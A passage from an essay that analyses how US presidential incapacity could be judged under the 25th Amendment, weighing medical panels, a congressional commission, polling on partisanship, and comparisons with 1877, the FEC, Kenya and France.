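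The delegates to the Constitutional Convention eventually limited impeachment to "Treason, Bribery, or other high Crimes and Misdemeanors", which don't include illness. Declaring war, unlike impeachment, doesn't require a trial. When Attorney General Herbert Brownell proposed in 1957 to rely on impeachment for disputed recoveries, critics replied that the process was long and complicated, and that Congress might not be in session. The vice president had no power to call it back into session.

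The permanence of removal by impeachment was a bigger problem. Suppose a president develops a severe depression that lifts after three months. Congress would have to charge him with an offence he had not committed, and if the Senate convicted him, he could not return when he was well. Rogers acknowledged in his speech that many members would hesitate to disgrace a sick man. He preferred a finding of inability by two-thirds of both houses, which a simple majority could later reverse.

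If a president is ill, has done nothing wrong and refuses to step aside, Section 4 is the only suitable way to transfer his powers. A cabinet's reluctance to use it therefore does more harm than it would if Congress had a second remedy.

### Better information for the same people

One can accept much of Brownell's case and still think the vice president and cabinet know too little. Abrams's advisory panel and the Working Group's senior physician would both give them better medical advice and leave the decision with them.

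Officials, as well as doctors, might notice a decline. *Protecting Against an Unable President* (Cholden-Brown, De Wolff et al., 2020), written by students at Fordham Law School's Democracy and the Constitution Clinic, recommended a way for officials to report concerns about a president's capacity. In 1987 such concerns reached Howard Baker only because he was about to become chief of staff and had sent an aide to ask around. With a regular channel, an official who saw the president lose track of several briefings could have reported it at the time, and someone could have compared that report with others.

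Much would depend on who received the reports. A chief of staff who wanted to protect the president could ignore them, as Reagan's aides set aside the question of a transfer in 1981. Sending them to the vice president would be better, since no transfer can happen without that person. But officials might use the reports to settle scores, and a president who learned of them might suspect a plot. Requiring first-hand observations, with names and dates, would discourage the weakest complaints and give the vice president something specific to show a doctor.

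Cholden-Brown and colleagues did not think better information would always be enough. They also proposed an "other body" that would act with the vice president in certain circumstances, so they only partly defend the cabinet's role.

Their remaining proposal, for new checks on the president's authority to use nuclear weapons, would help no matter who judges the president's capacity. The checks include procedures for notifying top national security officials when a president is considering using these weapons. Notification would give those officials a chance to object to a disastrous order during the days or weeks when a loyal cabinet was still deciding. It would not transfer any power or require anyone to call the president unable to serve.

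## Whether incapacity is a medical finding or a political judgment

Better medical advice would help the vice president and cabinet only if doctors can provide reliable findings. Abrams and Park both thought doctors could, as long as they assessed only impairment and left others to judge inability. Doctors who assess injured workers have long made this distinction, and Park applied their method to presidents.

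### Park's rating of Franklin Roosevelt

Park relied on the *Guides to the Evaluation of Permanent Impairment*, a handbook that the American Medical Association publishes for insurance and legal claims. Gilbert quotes the steps Park had in mind:

1. Physicians examine the president and run diagnostic tests.
2. They work out from the findings which bodily functions have suffered, and how badly.
3. They, or other physicians, compare the results with the criteria in the *Guides*.
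4. They combine everything relevant into one "whole person" impairment rating, expressed as a percentage.

In 1995, Park told the Working Group that the method would have rated Roosevelt "20–45 percent impaired by 1945". Roosevelt had congestive heart failure, chronic lung disease and periods of anaemia, all of which Park said "may adversely affect brain function". Each condition had its own percentage in the calculation. Park doubted that anyone would choose to be led by a president whose brain dysfunction was approaching 50%.

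Gilbert objects that the range is too wide to mean much. A president who is 20% impaired is very different from one who is 45% impaired, and Gilbert thinks Roosevelt could have done the job in either condition. He also objects to the word "may", since illnesses that may affect the brain need not do so. At the Yalta conference in February 1945, Roosevelt got the two things he most wanted: Stalin's promise to join the war against Japan and an agreement to establish the United Nations. Gilbert cites the political scientist Rose McDermott, who concluded that Roosevelt's condition came and went and apparently did not affect his performance there.

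Gilbert is right about the range, but Yalta is weaker evidence than he suggests. Stalin was to get control of parts of Manchuria in return for joining the war, so he had his own reasons to agree, and a good result does not show how clearly Roosevelt was thinking. Gilbert also quotes a fierce message to Stalin from April 1945, but aides draft many presidential messages. Park, however, did not identify any decision that Roosevelt got wrong because he was ill. By asking whether anyone would want such a president, Park also answered the question he had promised to leave to the vice president.

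A more precise percentage would not have solved the problem, because the *Guides* deliberately leave out the person's job. The ratings in the 2001 edition estimate a person's limitations "excluding work". Two claims in the California Workers' Compensation Appeals Board's *Mario Almaraz v. Environmental Recovery Services* show how much this omits. A doctor rated a truck driver with a back injury as 12% impaired but, without a formal job description, could not determine whether he could return to that job. Another doctor rated a school secretary with carpal tunnel syndrome as only 3% impaired in each arm. She had lost a quarter of her capacity for typing and gripping, and he concluded that she could not return to her old job. Conversely, a president rated as 45% impaired might still be able to serve.

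The timing is also wrong for most presidential illnesses. According to the American Medical Association's *AMA Guides® to the Evaluation of Permanent Impairment*, physicians rate a patient's impairment once the patient has reached "Maximum Medical Improvement", when no further recovery is likely. Roosevelt was getting worse. A president recovering from a stroke might not reach that point for months, but the vice president would need advice within days.

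### How often doctors agree

Park's range covers 25 percentage points, and psychiatrists assessing living patients have not been much more precise. In *The reproducibility of psychiatric evaluations of work disability*, Kunz, von Allmen and colleagues (2019) asked Swiss psychiatrists to judge how much work people with mental disorders could still do, from 0 to 100%. One psychiatrist interviewed each claimant and three others watched the recording. The standard error of a single rating was about 25 points in the first study, of 30 claimants, and 19 in the second, of 40 claimants, for which the psychiatrists received more intensive training. Even with the smaller error, two psychiatrists rating the same person could differ by as much as 54 points before the gap became statistically unusual. In an earlier survey, at least three-quarters of the psychiatrists, lawyers, judges and insurers would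 have accepted a gap of 25 points at most.

These psychiatrists disagreed not only about capacity for work, which Abrams would leave to others, but also about impairment. In *The reproducibility of structured functional assessments in a social security setting*, Kunz, Giezendanner and colleagues (2026) separately analysed the scores for mental functions such as memory, attention and emotional stability in the 280 ratings from the two studies. They thought psychiatrists might agree more about these functions, because they are closer to a psychiatrist's expertise. Reliability runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the ratings differ only because the patients do. It was 0.46 for mental functions and 0.45 for the capacity to do alternative work. This counts against Abrams and Park, since the psychiatrists were no more consistent on the supposedly medical half of the question than on the other half.

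Psychiatrists also disagreed about how much a given impairment reduces the capacity to work. Those who gave claimants the same "mild" score for functional limitations put their remaining work capacity anywhere from 5% to 100%, although the instructions said a mild limitation should not reduce it at all. Kunz and colleagues mostly blame poor training, and they note that psychiatrists "are not work experts". Interviewers who asked more about the claimant's work got noticeably better agreement, so a panel would probably do better if officials first described the president's duties to it in detail.

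Physicians can disagree most in the borderline cases where a panel would be most useful. In *Consistency of physician judgments of capacity to consent in mild Alzheimer's disease* (1997), five experienced physicians watched recorded interviews with 16 healthy older people and 29 patients with mild Alzheimer's disease, and judged whether each person was competent to consent to medical treatment. They agreed 98% of the time about the healthy people but only 56% of the time about the patients. Their kappa for the patients was 0.14, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

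Better methods can make capacity assessments much more reliable. Cairns, Maddock and colleagues (2005), in *Reliability of mental capacity assessments in psychiatric in-patients*, had two interviewers see the same 55 patients in London, one to seven days apart. Both used a structured interview about the patient's own treatment alongside an ordinary clinical interview. The interviewers agreed on whether the patient had capacity in 91% of cases (kappa 0.82). Senior clinicians who read only transcripts agreed less, with an average kappa of 0.60, but this rose to 0.84 for a second set of transcripts that came with a 200-word summary of each patient's history. That improvement supports Abrams's view that examiners should already know the president's medical history.

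Without a standard method, agreement between clinicians can fall again. Di Fazio, Morena and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent*, asked five specialists, among them a psychiatrist, a geriatrician and an anaesthetist, to interview 34 outpatients with schizophrenia in their own way. Their ratings of the same patients varied widely. Abrams's panel would also combine several specialties, so its members would need to agree on how to conduct the interview before they examined anyone.

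The London results are the best evidence for a panel, but they are hard to apply to a president. The patients faced one clear decision, whether to accept a particular treatment, and the interviewer gave them the relevant facts. A president makes dozens of unrelated decisions and often has to work out which facts matter.

The clinicians in London also disagreed about standards. Some thought a patient had capacity if he reasoned sensibly at some point in the interview, while others thought any serious inconsistency ruled it out. Cairns and colleagues suspected that raters were also more willing to find capacity in patients who made the "correct" choice by accepting treatment. *Value-impregnated factual claims may undermine medical decision-making* cites a survey of about 640 physicians in which 26% admitted that their own values influenced their judgments of capacity "rather much" or "very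 much". A doctor who finds a president's policies appalling might well set a stricter standard without noticing.

### What a short cognitive test can miss

The Montreal Cognitive Assessment, on which Trump scored 30 out of 30 in 2025, takes about ten minutes. According to *Floor and ceiling effects on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment*, the test gives six points each for attention and orientation, five for visual and planning tasks combined, five for recalling words after a delay, three each for naming and language, and two for abstract thinking.

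The test is good at finding people who need a closer look. *Screening for Mild Cognitive Impairment in the Preoperative Setting* cites an early validation study in which 90% of people with mild cognitive impairment scored 25 or below and 87% of unimpaired people scored higher. Another study found that the best cut-off was 21. If doctors used the higher cut-off to test 100 people of a president's age, and ten of them were impaired, the test would catch nine of the ten but also flag about 12 of the 90 unimpaired people. More than half of the low scores would be false alarms, so a low score should lead to a full examination rather than a declaration of inability.

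A high score can be misleading too, especially in someone with a lot of education. Such people tend to score well, and many may score at or near the maximum, which makes it hard to tell them apart. Some researchers therefore adjust for schooling. *Multidimensional sleep health is associated with mild cognitive impairment in older adults* used a Chinese version of the test, with a cut-off of 19 for people with six years of schooling or less and 24 for those with more than twelve. A president with a law degree who forgot four of the five words but got everything else right would score 26 and pass, even though trouble with recent memory is usually the first symptom of Alzheimer's disease.

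Abrams's yearly examination would provide a useful baseline, because a fall from 30 to 26 would worry doctors even though both scores count as normal. Longer tests would reveal more, but none of these tests would measure judgment directly. According to *Performing capacity evaluations*, a review for psychiatrists, there is no simple, quick test of decision-making capacity, and scores on the older Mini-Mental State Examination have not been found to predict it.

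### The Goldwater rule

Some psychiatrists have judged politicians without examining them. In 1964 the magazine *Fact* published a poll in which nearly 1,200 psychiatrists declared Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential candidate, psychologically unfit for the White House. Goldwater retired decades later as a respected elder statesman, as Kels recounts in *Political obfuscation and medical speculation*. The American Psychiatric Association began writing a code of ethics in 1970 and published it in 1973, according to *Codes of ethics for psychiatrists*. The code includes the Goldwater rule, which cautions psychiatrists against giving a professional opinion about anyone without examining them and getting their authorisation. In 2017 the American Medical Association adopted similar guidance for all physicians who speak to the media.

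An authorised examination satisfies the rule, so if a president agrees to see the panel and lets it report, its psychiatrist can give an opinion as any other consultant would. Abrams also wanted significant findings published, however, and a president might consent to the examination but not to publication. Congress could try to supply the authorisation by statute, though psychiatrists could reasonably dispute whether a law can replace a patient's permission.

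If a president refused to be examined, the psychiatrists on Raskin's commission would be in a much harder position. They could consider the refusal, as the bill requires, along with testimony from staff. But if they declared that the president had a mental disorder, they would be diagnosing someone they had not examined, which the Goldwater Rule warns against. The former officials on the commission would not be bound by this rule, so they might say more about the president's condition than the psychiatrists, who have more relevant training.

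An opinion that meets the rule's conditions can still be wrong. Gilbert gives the example of Reagan's attacker, John Hinckley. When Hinckley sought unsupervised family visits in 1987, a psychiatrist testified that he was no longer a danger to anyone. Hinckley's father turned out to be paying the psychiatrist, and others testified that Hinckley was still severely ill and dangerous. Gilbert expects similar disagreements over a president. The comparison is a little unfair to Abrams, because no family would hire his panel, but it shows that access to a patient doesn't guarantee agreement.

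### Coma, early dementia and recklessness

How much a panel could establish depends on what is wrong with the president. A coma is the easiest case. Clinicians agree quite well about levels of consciousness, with kappas of 0.60 to 0.85 on three standard bedside scales, according to *Classification of Level of Consciousness in a Neurological ICU Using Physiological Data*. A president in a coma cannot make or communicate any decision, so a diagnosis of coma establishes inability on any reasonable definition. The panel would be most useful later, for estimating how long the coma might last and checking whether a president who had woken up could think clearly.

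Early dementia is much harder to judge because it has no clear starting point. *Alzheimer's Dementia and the Presidency* explains that cognitive difficulties can begin 3 to 20 years before family and friends recognise a problem. The patient may be confused and lucid on the same day, and may play any song on the piano from memory but forget the way home from the shop. A panel could establish that a president's memory had declined since the previous year, and brain scans and spinal fluid tests could help identify the cause. But the panel could not find a day on which the president became unable to serve.

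Somebody has to choose how much decline is too much, and that choice greatly affects who passes a capacity test. In *Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer's Disease in Providing Informed Consent*, researchers tested 37 people with the disease on the abilities needed to consent to research. On the same answers, 31 patients failed on at least one ability when the pass marks were based on healthy people's scores, and 23 did when they were based on experts' judgment. The pass mark for a president depends on how much risk the country should accept and how far staff can make up for a poor memory, and doctors have no special authority on either.

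An independent body could make the political decision easier by testing the abilities the job requires. It might test whether the president can remember the main points of a briefing overnight, notice when two advisers contradict each other, and give the same reasons for a decision two days in a row. A vice president would learn far more from "The president often cannot recall decisions from the day before" than from "30% impaired".

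Reckless conduct without illness is a separate case. A president might order an attack against all advice, knowing that it could start a wider war, and calmly explain why he accepts the risk. The panel should examine him if this is out of character, since a sudden change in behaviour can be a symptom of disease. If it finds no disease, it has nothing more to contribute. The decision may be disastrous, but doctors are no better than anyone else at judging foreign policy. Nor can they reliably forecast dangerous behaviour. *Forensic psychiatry, one subspecialty with two ethics* reviews the work of the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum, who argued in 1992 that predictions of dangerousness cannot be objective because they have no scientific basis.

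The fourth ground in Raskin's bill, "any other condition or contingency", would matter most here. The grounds for bodily disease and mental disorder already cover coma and dementia. The fourth would let the commission and the vice president declare a healthy president unable to serve if he lacked "sufficient understanding or capacity". The president in the example understands the danger, so an honest commission should find him able. But if another president, also with no diagnosis, repeatedly failed to grasp that his orders would start a war, the commission could reasonably find that he lacked understanding.

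In practice, commissioners would find it hard to tell a president who can't understand a risk from one who doesn't care about it, and those who feared the president would be tempted to confuse the two. Because eight of the members would be doctors, the public might also mistake a political verdict for a medical one. If Congress keeps the fourth ground, it should require the commission to identify the decisions the president failed to understand and give its evidence.

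### When a diagnosis replaces evidence

Disability advocates have the opposite worry, that officials will treat a diagnosis as proof that someone cannot do a job. The law in some places already guards against this. Di Fazio and colleagues credit a 1978 Italian law with ending the automatic link between a psychiatric diagnosis and incapacity. They also cite Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which calls on governments to give disabled people access to the support they may need to exercise their legal capacity. The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it.

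Doctors can disagree about a patient's capacity even when they have the same information. *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa* describes a survey in which physicians in Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States read about the same patient. Between 23% and 35% in each country thought she lacked the capacity to make decisions. Of the 30 American physicians who took this view, 27 gave the psychopathology of anorexia as a reason. This was not necessarily prejudice, since anorexia can distort a person's reasoning about food and treatment, but most of their American colleagues thought she could decide.

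Such assumptions have harmed politicians. In 1972 Senator Thomas Eagleton had to withdraw as the Democratic candidate for vice president after 18 days, when the public learned that he had been hospitalized three times for depression and had received electroconvulsive therapy. He had not been fully candid with George McGovern, the presidential candidate, which was a fair reason for concern. But his medical history was not evidence that he was doing his job badly, and he stayed in the Senate until 1987.

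Kels notes that historians now rank many of the sickest presidents, including some with mental illness, among the best. A ranking covers a whole presidency, so it can't show that a president performed well during the worst months of an illness. The rankings are still a good reason not to presume that a sick president is a bad one. Roosevelt's paralysed legs would have counted as an impairment under the *Guides* from his first day in office, but they did not stop him from serving for twelve years.

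Examiners could avoid relying on a diagnosis by testing presidents with whatever help they would have at work. If a stroke leaves a president unable to speak but able to type, the panel should provide a keyboard before deciding whether he or she can still communicate a decision.

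## Whether a body chosen by politicians can be trusted

Even if its members were unbiased, a commission could examine a president carefully, reach the right answer and still fail, because much of the public might believe its members had voted by party. Seventeen fair-minded people could find a president unable to serve after a stroke, and his supporters could still reject the finding once they learned who had appointed the nine who voted for it. His opponents could just as easily dismiss a finding that he was well as a cover-up.

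Disbelief in the finding could help a president who contested it. Just over a third of either house could return him to power, and many of those legislators would depend on voters who had supported him. In the meantime, the vice president would give orders to officials and soldiers, some of whom might consider the transfer illegitimate.

### Split votes

Bayh thought a four-to-three vote by a panel of doctors would alarm people rather than reassure them. Abrams answered that five-to-four decisions of the Supreme Court "are legion" and have "hardly shaken the foundations of the republic". Gilbert replied that such decisions often cause fury. After the Court struck down limits on corporate campaign spending in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), Barack Obama rebuked the justices to their faces in his State of the Union address. Gilbert also says that *United States v. Windsor* (2013), which struck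 down a federal law against recognising same-sex marriages, provoked a counterattack in several states, including an Indiana law that legislators had to amend quickly after a public outcry.

These rulings made people angry, probably more because of what the Court decided than because the votes were close. *Brown v. Board of Education*, which ended legal segregation in schools in 1954, was unanimous, and southern states still resisted it for years. *Roe v. Wade*, which also angered many people, was decided by seven votes to two.

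A closer parallel is *Bush v. Gore* (2000), in which five of nine justices stopped the Florida recount, settling a presidential election. Al Gore said he strongly disagreed and conceded the next day. Abrams was right that the country can accept a close vote, even about the presidency. But the Court had two centuries of authority, and Gore had nowhere left to appeal. A president who lost before a new panel with no record could go straight to Congress.

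Gilbert's better argument is about how Congress could use a divided panel. Suppose the panel's Republican psychiatrists found a Democratic president mentally ill, and its Democratic ones considered him well enough to stay. Members of Congress could then vote with their party and each cite an eminent doctor who had examined the president. They can already find doctors on television who agree with them, but those doctors have not examined him.

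If the panel split by party, legislators could use the split to justify voting with their own party. Because a contested finding needs two-thirds of each house, this would nearly always help the president, so a split panel might leave an impaired president safer than no panel would. A unanimous panel, or a close vote with appointees of both parties on each side, would make it much harder for his party's legislators to ignore his condition. The members who joined a declaration would presumably have to sign it, so everyone could see whether the panel had split by party.

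### How each party has used the amendment

In April 2026, Rep. Jamie Raskin's office called his bill "scrupulously bipartisan" and attacked Trump's conduct in the same announcement. Raskin said public trust in Trump's ability to do the job had fallen to "unprecedented lows", but polling on mental fitness, at least, doesn't support that. In a survey that month, Fox News (2026) found that 55% of voters thought Trump lacked the mental soundness to serve, slightly below his high of 56% in 2023 and well below the 65% who said the same of Biden in July 2024.

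Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker, had the same difficulty when she and Raskin presented the 2020 version less than a month before an election. "This is not about President Trump," she said, but added that he showed the need for a process. McCarthy (2020) reports that Trump responded by accusing her of planning to replace Biden with Kamala Harris, a claim with no factual basis.

Republicans turned to Section 4 when Biden was president. On 28 June 2024, the day after his poor debate performance, Chip Roy of Texas and Clay Higgins of Louisiana introduced *H. Res. 1336* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024), which called on Harris to convene the cabinet and declare Biden incapable. Nancy Mace of South Carolina introduced another resolution, *H. Res. 1373* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024), on 22 July, the day after Biden left the race. Rep. Derrick Van Orden of Wisconsin demanded the same thing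 in *Van Orden Calls on Vice President Harris to Invoke the 25th Amendment* (2024) and called Biden's cognitive decline "irrefutable". Biden's physician had declared him fit for duty five months earlier.

The sponsors of the commission bills are just as one-sided. No Republican had signed on to the 2026 bill by early May, according to The Lobby News' *H.R. 8275*, and LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2020) lists 43 Democrats and no Republicans as sponsors of the 2020 version.

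Each party might have been right about the other's president, so none of this proves that anyone was insincere. But voters have mostly heard Section 4 used as an accusation, and Raskin will find it hard to change that while he is also considering impeachment. Even the watchdog group CREW, which stresses that the amendment does not cover policy disagreements, opened its letter supporting the bill with concerns about Trump.

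### What voters think

Voters also disagree by party. In January 2026, YouGov asked 1,134 adult citizens about both presidents for *Donald Trump’s Health and Age* (2026). In February, Reuters and Ipsos asked 4,638 adults whether certain descriptions fitted Trump, and The Jerusalem Post and Mediaite (2026) reported the answers.

| Poll | View | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
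| YouGov | Health and age severely limit Trump's ability to do the job | 36% | 68% | 8% |
| YouGov | Health and age severely limited Biden's ability to do the job | 66% | 48% | 88% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Trump is "mentally sharp and able to deal with challenges" | 45% | 19% | 81% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Trump is becoming "erratic with age" | 61% | 89% | 30% |

The parties were 60 points apart over Trump alone, and a difference between him and Biden can't explain that gap. The two men may well have differed, though, and people were judging Biden with hindsight. Suspicion of a cover-up also split by party. YouGov found that 81% of Democrats and 11% of Republicans believed someone was hiding the state of Trump's health, while 44% of Democrats and 90% of Republicans believed it of Biden's.

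Some voters do doubt a president from their own party, though. In July 2024, only about three in ten Democrats were extremely or very confident of Biden's mental capability, and nearly two-thirds wanted him to withdraw, according to an AP-NORC poll reported by Fortune (2024). Pew Research Center (2026) found that 66% of Republicans were confident in Trump's mental fitness in January 2026, down from three-quarters a year earlier. In the April Fox News poll, at least nine in ten Republicans who identified with Trump's MAGA movement thought he had the qualities to serve, but only about six in ten or fewer of the other Republicans agreed. A commission might persuade these less committed voters, especially if the president's own party had appointed some of the members who found against him.

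In the latest Fox News poll, from November, 57% of voters thought Trump lacked the "mental acuity" to serve effectively (Political Wire, *Majority Say Trump Doesn’t Have Mental Acuity Needed*, 2026). The April question was about "mental soundness", so the two-point difference means little.

Wording matters even more when pollsters ask about Section 4 itself. In April 2026 Napolitan News Service (2026) told 1,000 registered voters that the vice president and most of the cabinet can declare a president unable to perform his duties. It then asked whether Trump should be "declared unable to perform his duties and removed from power". Forty-nine percent said yes and 39% said no. In July 2024 the figures for Biden were 47% and 37%. The question left out the president's right to contest the declaration. The pollster's summary, *Just 40% Convinced Trump Is Capable of Serving* (2026), reports that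 18% of Republican voters wanted Trump removed, but it wrongly gives the cabinet's role to Congress.

Support for using the amendment against Biden looked much lower when people could choose his resignation instead. About three weeks after the July 2024 poll, Issues & Insights (2024) asked 1,488 adults whether it would be best for the country for Biden to finish his term, step down, or be removed under the 25th Amendment, with "not sure" as a fourth option. Only 20% chose the amendment, while 21% wanted him to step down. Biden had ended his campaign between the two polls, which may explain part of the drop. In a repeat of the poll in late August, 67% of Democrats, 44% of independents and 37% of Republicans wanted him to finish his term (Townhall, 2024). Some of those Republicans may have preferred a weakened Biden to Harris running as the sitting president.

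None of these polls included a question about a commission. The closest evidence is an Axios-Ipsos poll on health requirements for presidents, such as sharing their medical records. More than three-quarters of Republicans, Democrats and independents supported each requirement (Axios, 2025). Americans evidently agree much more about rules for presidents in general than about a particular president's health, which is a good reason to write the rules before anyone knows whom they will affect.

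### The Electoral Commission of 1877

Feerick recalled the commission that settled the election of 1876. It was meant to be balanced between the parties. Samuel Tilden, the Democrat, was one electoral vote short of a majority, and 20 votes from four states were in dispute. Congress appointed five senators, five representatives and five Supreme Court justices to decide. The ten legislators were evenly divided, and so were the first four justices, who were to choose the fifth.

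Most people expected the justices to choose David Davis, an independent. But the Illinois legislature elected Davis to the Senate, he declined to serve on the commission, and the justices chose Joseph Bradley, a Republican. The commission then decided the crucial questions by eight votes to seven, always in favour of the Republican, Rutherford Hayes, who won by 185 electoral votes to 184. Democrats in the House delayed the count until 2 March, two days before the outgoing president's term ended. They let Hayes take office but did not accept that he had won, and mocked him as "His Fraudulency".

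Raskin's commission would share the weakest part of the 1877 plan, which depended on one trusted neutral member who turned out to be unavailable. If the commission split along party lines, its elected chair would cast the deciding vote.

The comparison is unfair to Raskin in other ways. Two-thirds of the 1877 commissioners were serving legislators, whom his bill would exclude. Their votes also decided which party won the presidency, while a finding under Section 4 transfers power to the vice president, who almost always belongs to the president's party. Democrats would have gained much less from replacing Trump with Vance than Republicans gained from Hayes's victory.

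The body's finding would also have less legal force than the 1877 decisions. Those decisions, made by eight votes to seven, stood unless both houses rejected them. Only the Democratic House did, so Hayes became president for four years. A contested finding of inability fails unless two-thirds of each house upholds it, so a party-line vote of nine to eight could probably keep a president from power for only a few weeks.

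### Deadlock at the Federal Election Commission

The Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, has six seats and no tie-breaking member. No party may hold more than three seats, and most important actions, including opening an investigation, need four votes. When each party holds three seats, neither can take these actions without a vote from the other. The commissioners agree on most routine matters but have often split three to three on contentious ones, especially since about 2008. A tied case usually ends with no action. For long periods in 2019, 2020 and 2025, the agency also had fewer than four members, too few to take enforcement action.

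This is a fair guide to how Raskin's commission might behave without a chair, when nine of 16 members would have to agree. A deadlock would leave the president in power, which is right if he is well but dangerous if he isn't.

However, the election commissioners disagree about policy as well as facts. Republican commissioners have often been sceptical of regulating political spending in general, so a Republican may vote against investigating even a Democrat. Whether a president can remember yesterday's briefing is a narrower question, and evidence is more likely to change someone's vote on it. The election commissioners also have time to settle into opposing camps because they deal with similar disputes year after year, whereas a commission on presidential capacity might not examine anyone for decades.

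Congress should probably accept some risk of deadlock on the commission to avoid letting a single tie-breaker decide. A nine-to-eight finding along party lines would almost certainly fail in Congress if the president contested it, after weeks of two people claiming the same powers. This advice depends on the cabinet keeping its own power to act, because otherwise a deadlocked commission would leave no way to declare an impaired president unable to serve.

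### A start date after the next election

Delaying the commission until the next presidential term would keep party leaders from choosing its first members with Trump in mind, but later appointments would have a similar flaw. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 8275* (2026), leaders could wait until after each presidential election to choose new members. They would then be choosing people to judge the winner, whom they had just campaigned for or against.

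Park would fill the seats before the inauguration, but filling them before the election would be better still. In the summer of 2028, neither party's leaders could be sure whether they were picking people to examine their own president or the other party's, so both would have a reason to choose fair members.

The drawback of the delay is that the country would still depend on Vance and the cabinet if Trump became seriously ill. Leaders could also guess fairly well who would win when a popular president was running for a second term.

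### Nomination by professional bodies

Abrams proposed that the Institute of Medicine shortlist the doctors. Gilbert objects that because the health secretary would approve the panel, presidents would choose secretaries mainly for partisan loyalty. This objection is overstated, because presidents already value loyalty in a cabinet. Congress could also omit the secretary's approval.

The more serious drawback is that professional bodies do not answer to voters, and many people no longer regard them as neutral. Medical associations lobby Congress, and since the pandemic Republicans have trusted scientists less than Democrats have. One party could therefore see an academy's shortlist as hostile even if the other considered it nonpartisan. There is also no obvious professional body to nominate former secretaries of state.

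Congress could ask for a long list of doctors and let each party's leaders strike some names, much as trial lawyers do with jurors. This would exclude the doctors each side distrusted most, but perhaps also some of the most outspoken and independent ones.

### A supermajority

Requiring 12 of the 17 votes, instead of nine, would guarantee at least three votes from each party's appointees. The public and Congress would find such a result much easier to believe.

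A supermajority requirement might not hold, because Section 4 refers to "a majority" of the other body. If nine commissioners and the vice president signed a declaration, they could argue that the Constitution made it valid even if the statute required more votes. Congress could get a similar result by changing the membership instead. Suppose each party's leaders chose six members and a professional body chose the other five. Nine votes would still be a majority, but one party's six appointees would need three of the professional body's five to join them.

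All these designs make it easier for a small group to protect an impaired president. Under a 12-vote rule, six members could block a finding. That would matter far more in early dementia than in a coma, because experienced physicians can disagree about the capacity of a patient with early dementia even without political pressure.

Requiring a supermajority to elect the chair would have fewer drawbacks. The amendment does not mention a chair, so Congress could require 12 of the 16 votes, which would have to include at least four from each side. If the members could not agree, the seat would stay empty. Of the possible changes, this one deals most directly with what went wrong in 1877.

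### Staggered terms

The members of Raskin's commission would all begin and end their terms together. If Congress staggered the terms, as Abrams proposed for his panel, no single group of leaders could choose all the members. But the bill already fixes the balance between the parties, so staggering would not change it. Staggering would be more useful for seats filled by a professional body.

Staggering terms also conflicts with choosing members before an election. If one or two seats fell vacant each year, leaders would fill some of them during a president's term, perhaps after rumours about the president's health had begun. Congress could avoid this with eight-year terms, filling half the seats before each presidential election, but the commission would then be older. A former secretary of state appointed at 74 would serve until 82, and the bill's lack of a removal procedure would matter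 more.

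## Whether such a body would act and the leader would cooperate

Even a commission that both parties trusted would need to learn about the president's condition, and the president might not want it to. Kalt warned in 2020 that Raskin's bill could make secrecy worse. American presidents have nearly always hidden or played down their impairments, he wrote, and a commission "would heighten the incentives" to do so. A president who admits to a small stroke today risks bad headlines, but with a commission in place, he would also risk an examination that could end with the vice president in charge.

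Abrams predicted the opposite, that a president who expected a panel to report an illness would announce it first. Both could be right, because they had different bodies in mind. Abrams's doctors would examine the president every year, so hiding a chronic illness would probably fail eventually. Raskin's commission would examine a president only when Congress ordered it to, and a president who managed to seem healthy might never meet its members. His bill makes discovery more damaging to the president without making it much more likely, and that combination is the most likely to encourage hiding.

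Kalt's argument has a limit, however, because presidents hid serious illnesses long before anyone could take away their powers. In 1893 surgeons secretly removed a tumour from Grover Cleveland's mouth aboard a yacht, and Wilson's circle concealed his stroke. A commission could hardly have made either administration more secretive. A commission might do more harm in ordinary cases, where a president's doctor might avoid ordering a memory test because the commission could later ask to see the result.

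### Kenya's tribunal

Kenya's constitution of 2010 contains an unusually complete written procedure for judging a president's capacity. The text is in the Kenya Law Reform Commission's *144. Removal of President on grounds of incapacity*:

1. Any legislator in the National Assembly can propose an investigation of the president's physical or mental capacity, if at least a quarter of all members support the motion.
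2. If a majority of all members vote for the motion, the Speaker informs the chief justice within two days.
3. Within seven days, the chief justice appoints a tribunal of five. The body that regulates doctors nominates three of them, the body that regulates advocates nominates a lawyer, and the president nominates the fifth.
4. The tribunal reports within 14 days.
5. The Speaker puts the report before the Assembly within another seven days.
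6. If the tribunal has found the president incapable, the Assembly votes on whether to ratify the report. A majority of all members removes the president from office.

The steps before the report reaches the Assembly can take 30 days, and Article 144 sets no deadline for the final vote. The president keeps his powers throughout. If he is too ill to nominate a tribunal member, a relative nominates one for him.

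The best feature of this design is that neither the politicians nor the tribunal can remove a president alone. If the tribunal finds him capable, the case ends without appeal, but if it finds him incapable, the elected members still have to agree. A hostile majority could order an inquiry, as Rogers feared in 1958, but it could not act against a president the tribunal had cleared. The deputy president, who would take over, has no vote and so cannot block the process as a US vice president can.

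Removal is permanent, even if the president later recovers. The procedure is also too slow for an emergency. Another article lets the deputy president act while the president is temporarily incapacitated, but it doesn't specify who decides when the president is incapacitated.

Article 144 requires the tribunal to "inquire into the matter" but does not require the president to undergo an examination or set a penalty for refusing one. No Kenyan president has lost office under the article, so nobody knows what the tribunal's three doctors would do if a president refused to be examined.

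### Who may ask in France and California

France has had a body with similar authority since 1958. Its Constitutional Council can declare the president incapacitated by an absolute majority of its members, and the president of the Senate then takes over most of the president's functions. The president of the Republic appoints three members, and the presidents of the two houses of parliament appoint three each. Former presidents may also sit. But the Council can consider a president's capacity only if the government asks, and the president appoints the prime minister and the other ministers.

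No French government has ever asked the Constitutional Council to rule that a president was incapacitated. Georges Pompidou died of a blood cancer in office in April 1974, after official statements had blamed his absences on flu. François Mitterrand promised regular health bulletins when he took office in May 1981, and six months later doctors found that he had prostate cancer. His physician, Claude Gubler, signed bulletins that left out the cancer, and the public learned of it only in September 1992. In a book published just after Mitterrand's death in 1996, Gubler wrote that the president had been unable to do his job from November 1994, six months before his second term ended.

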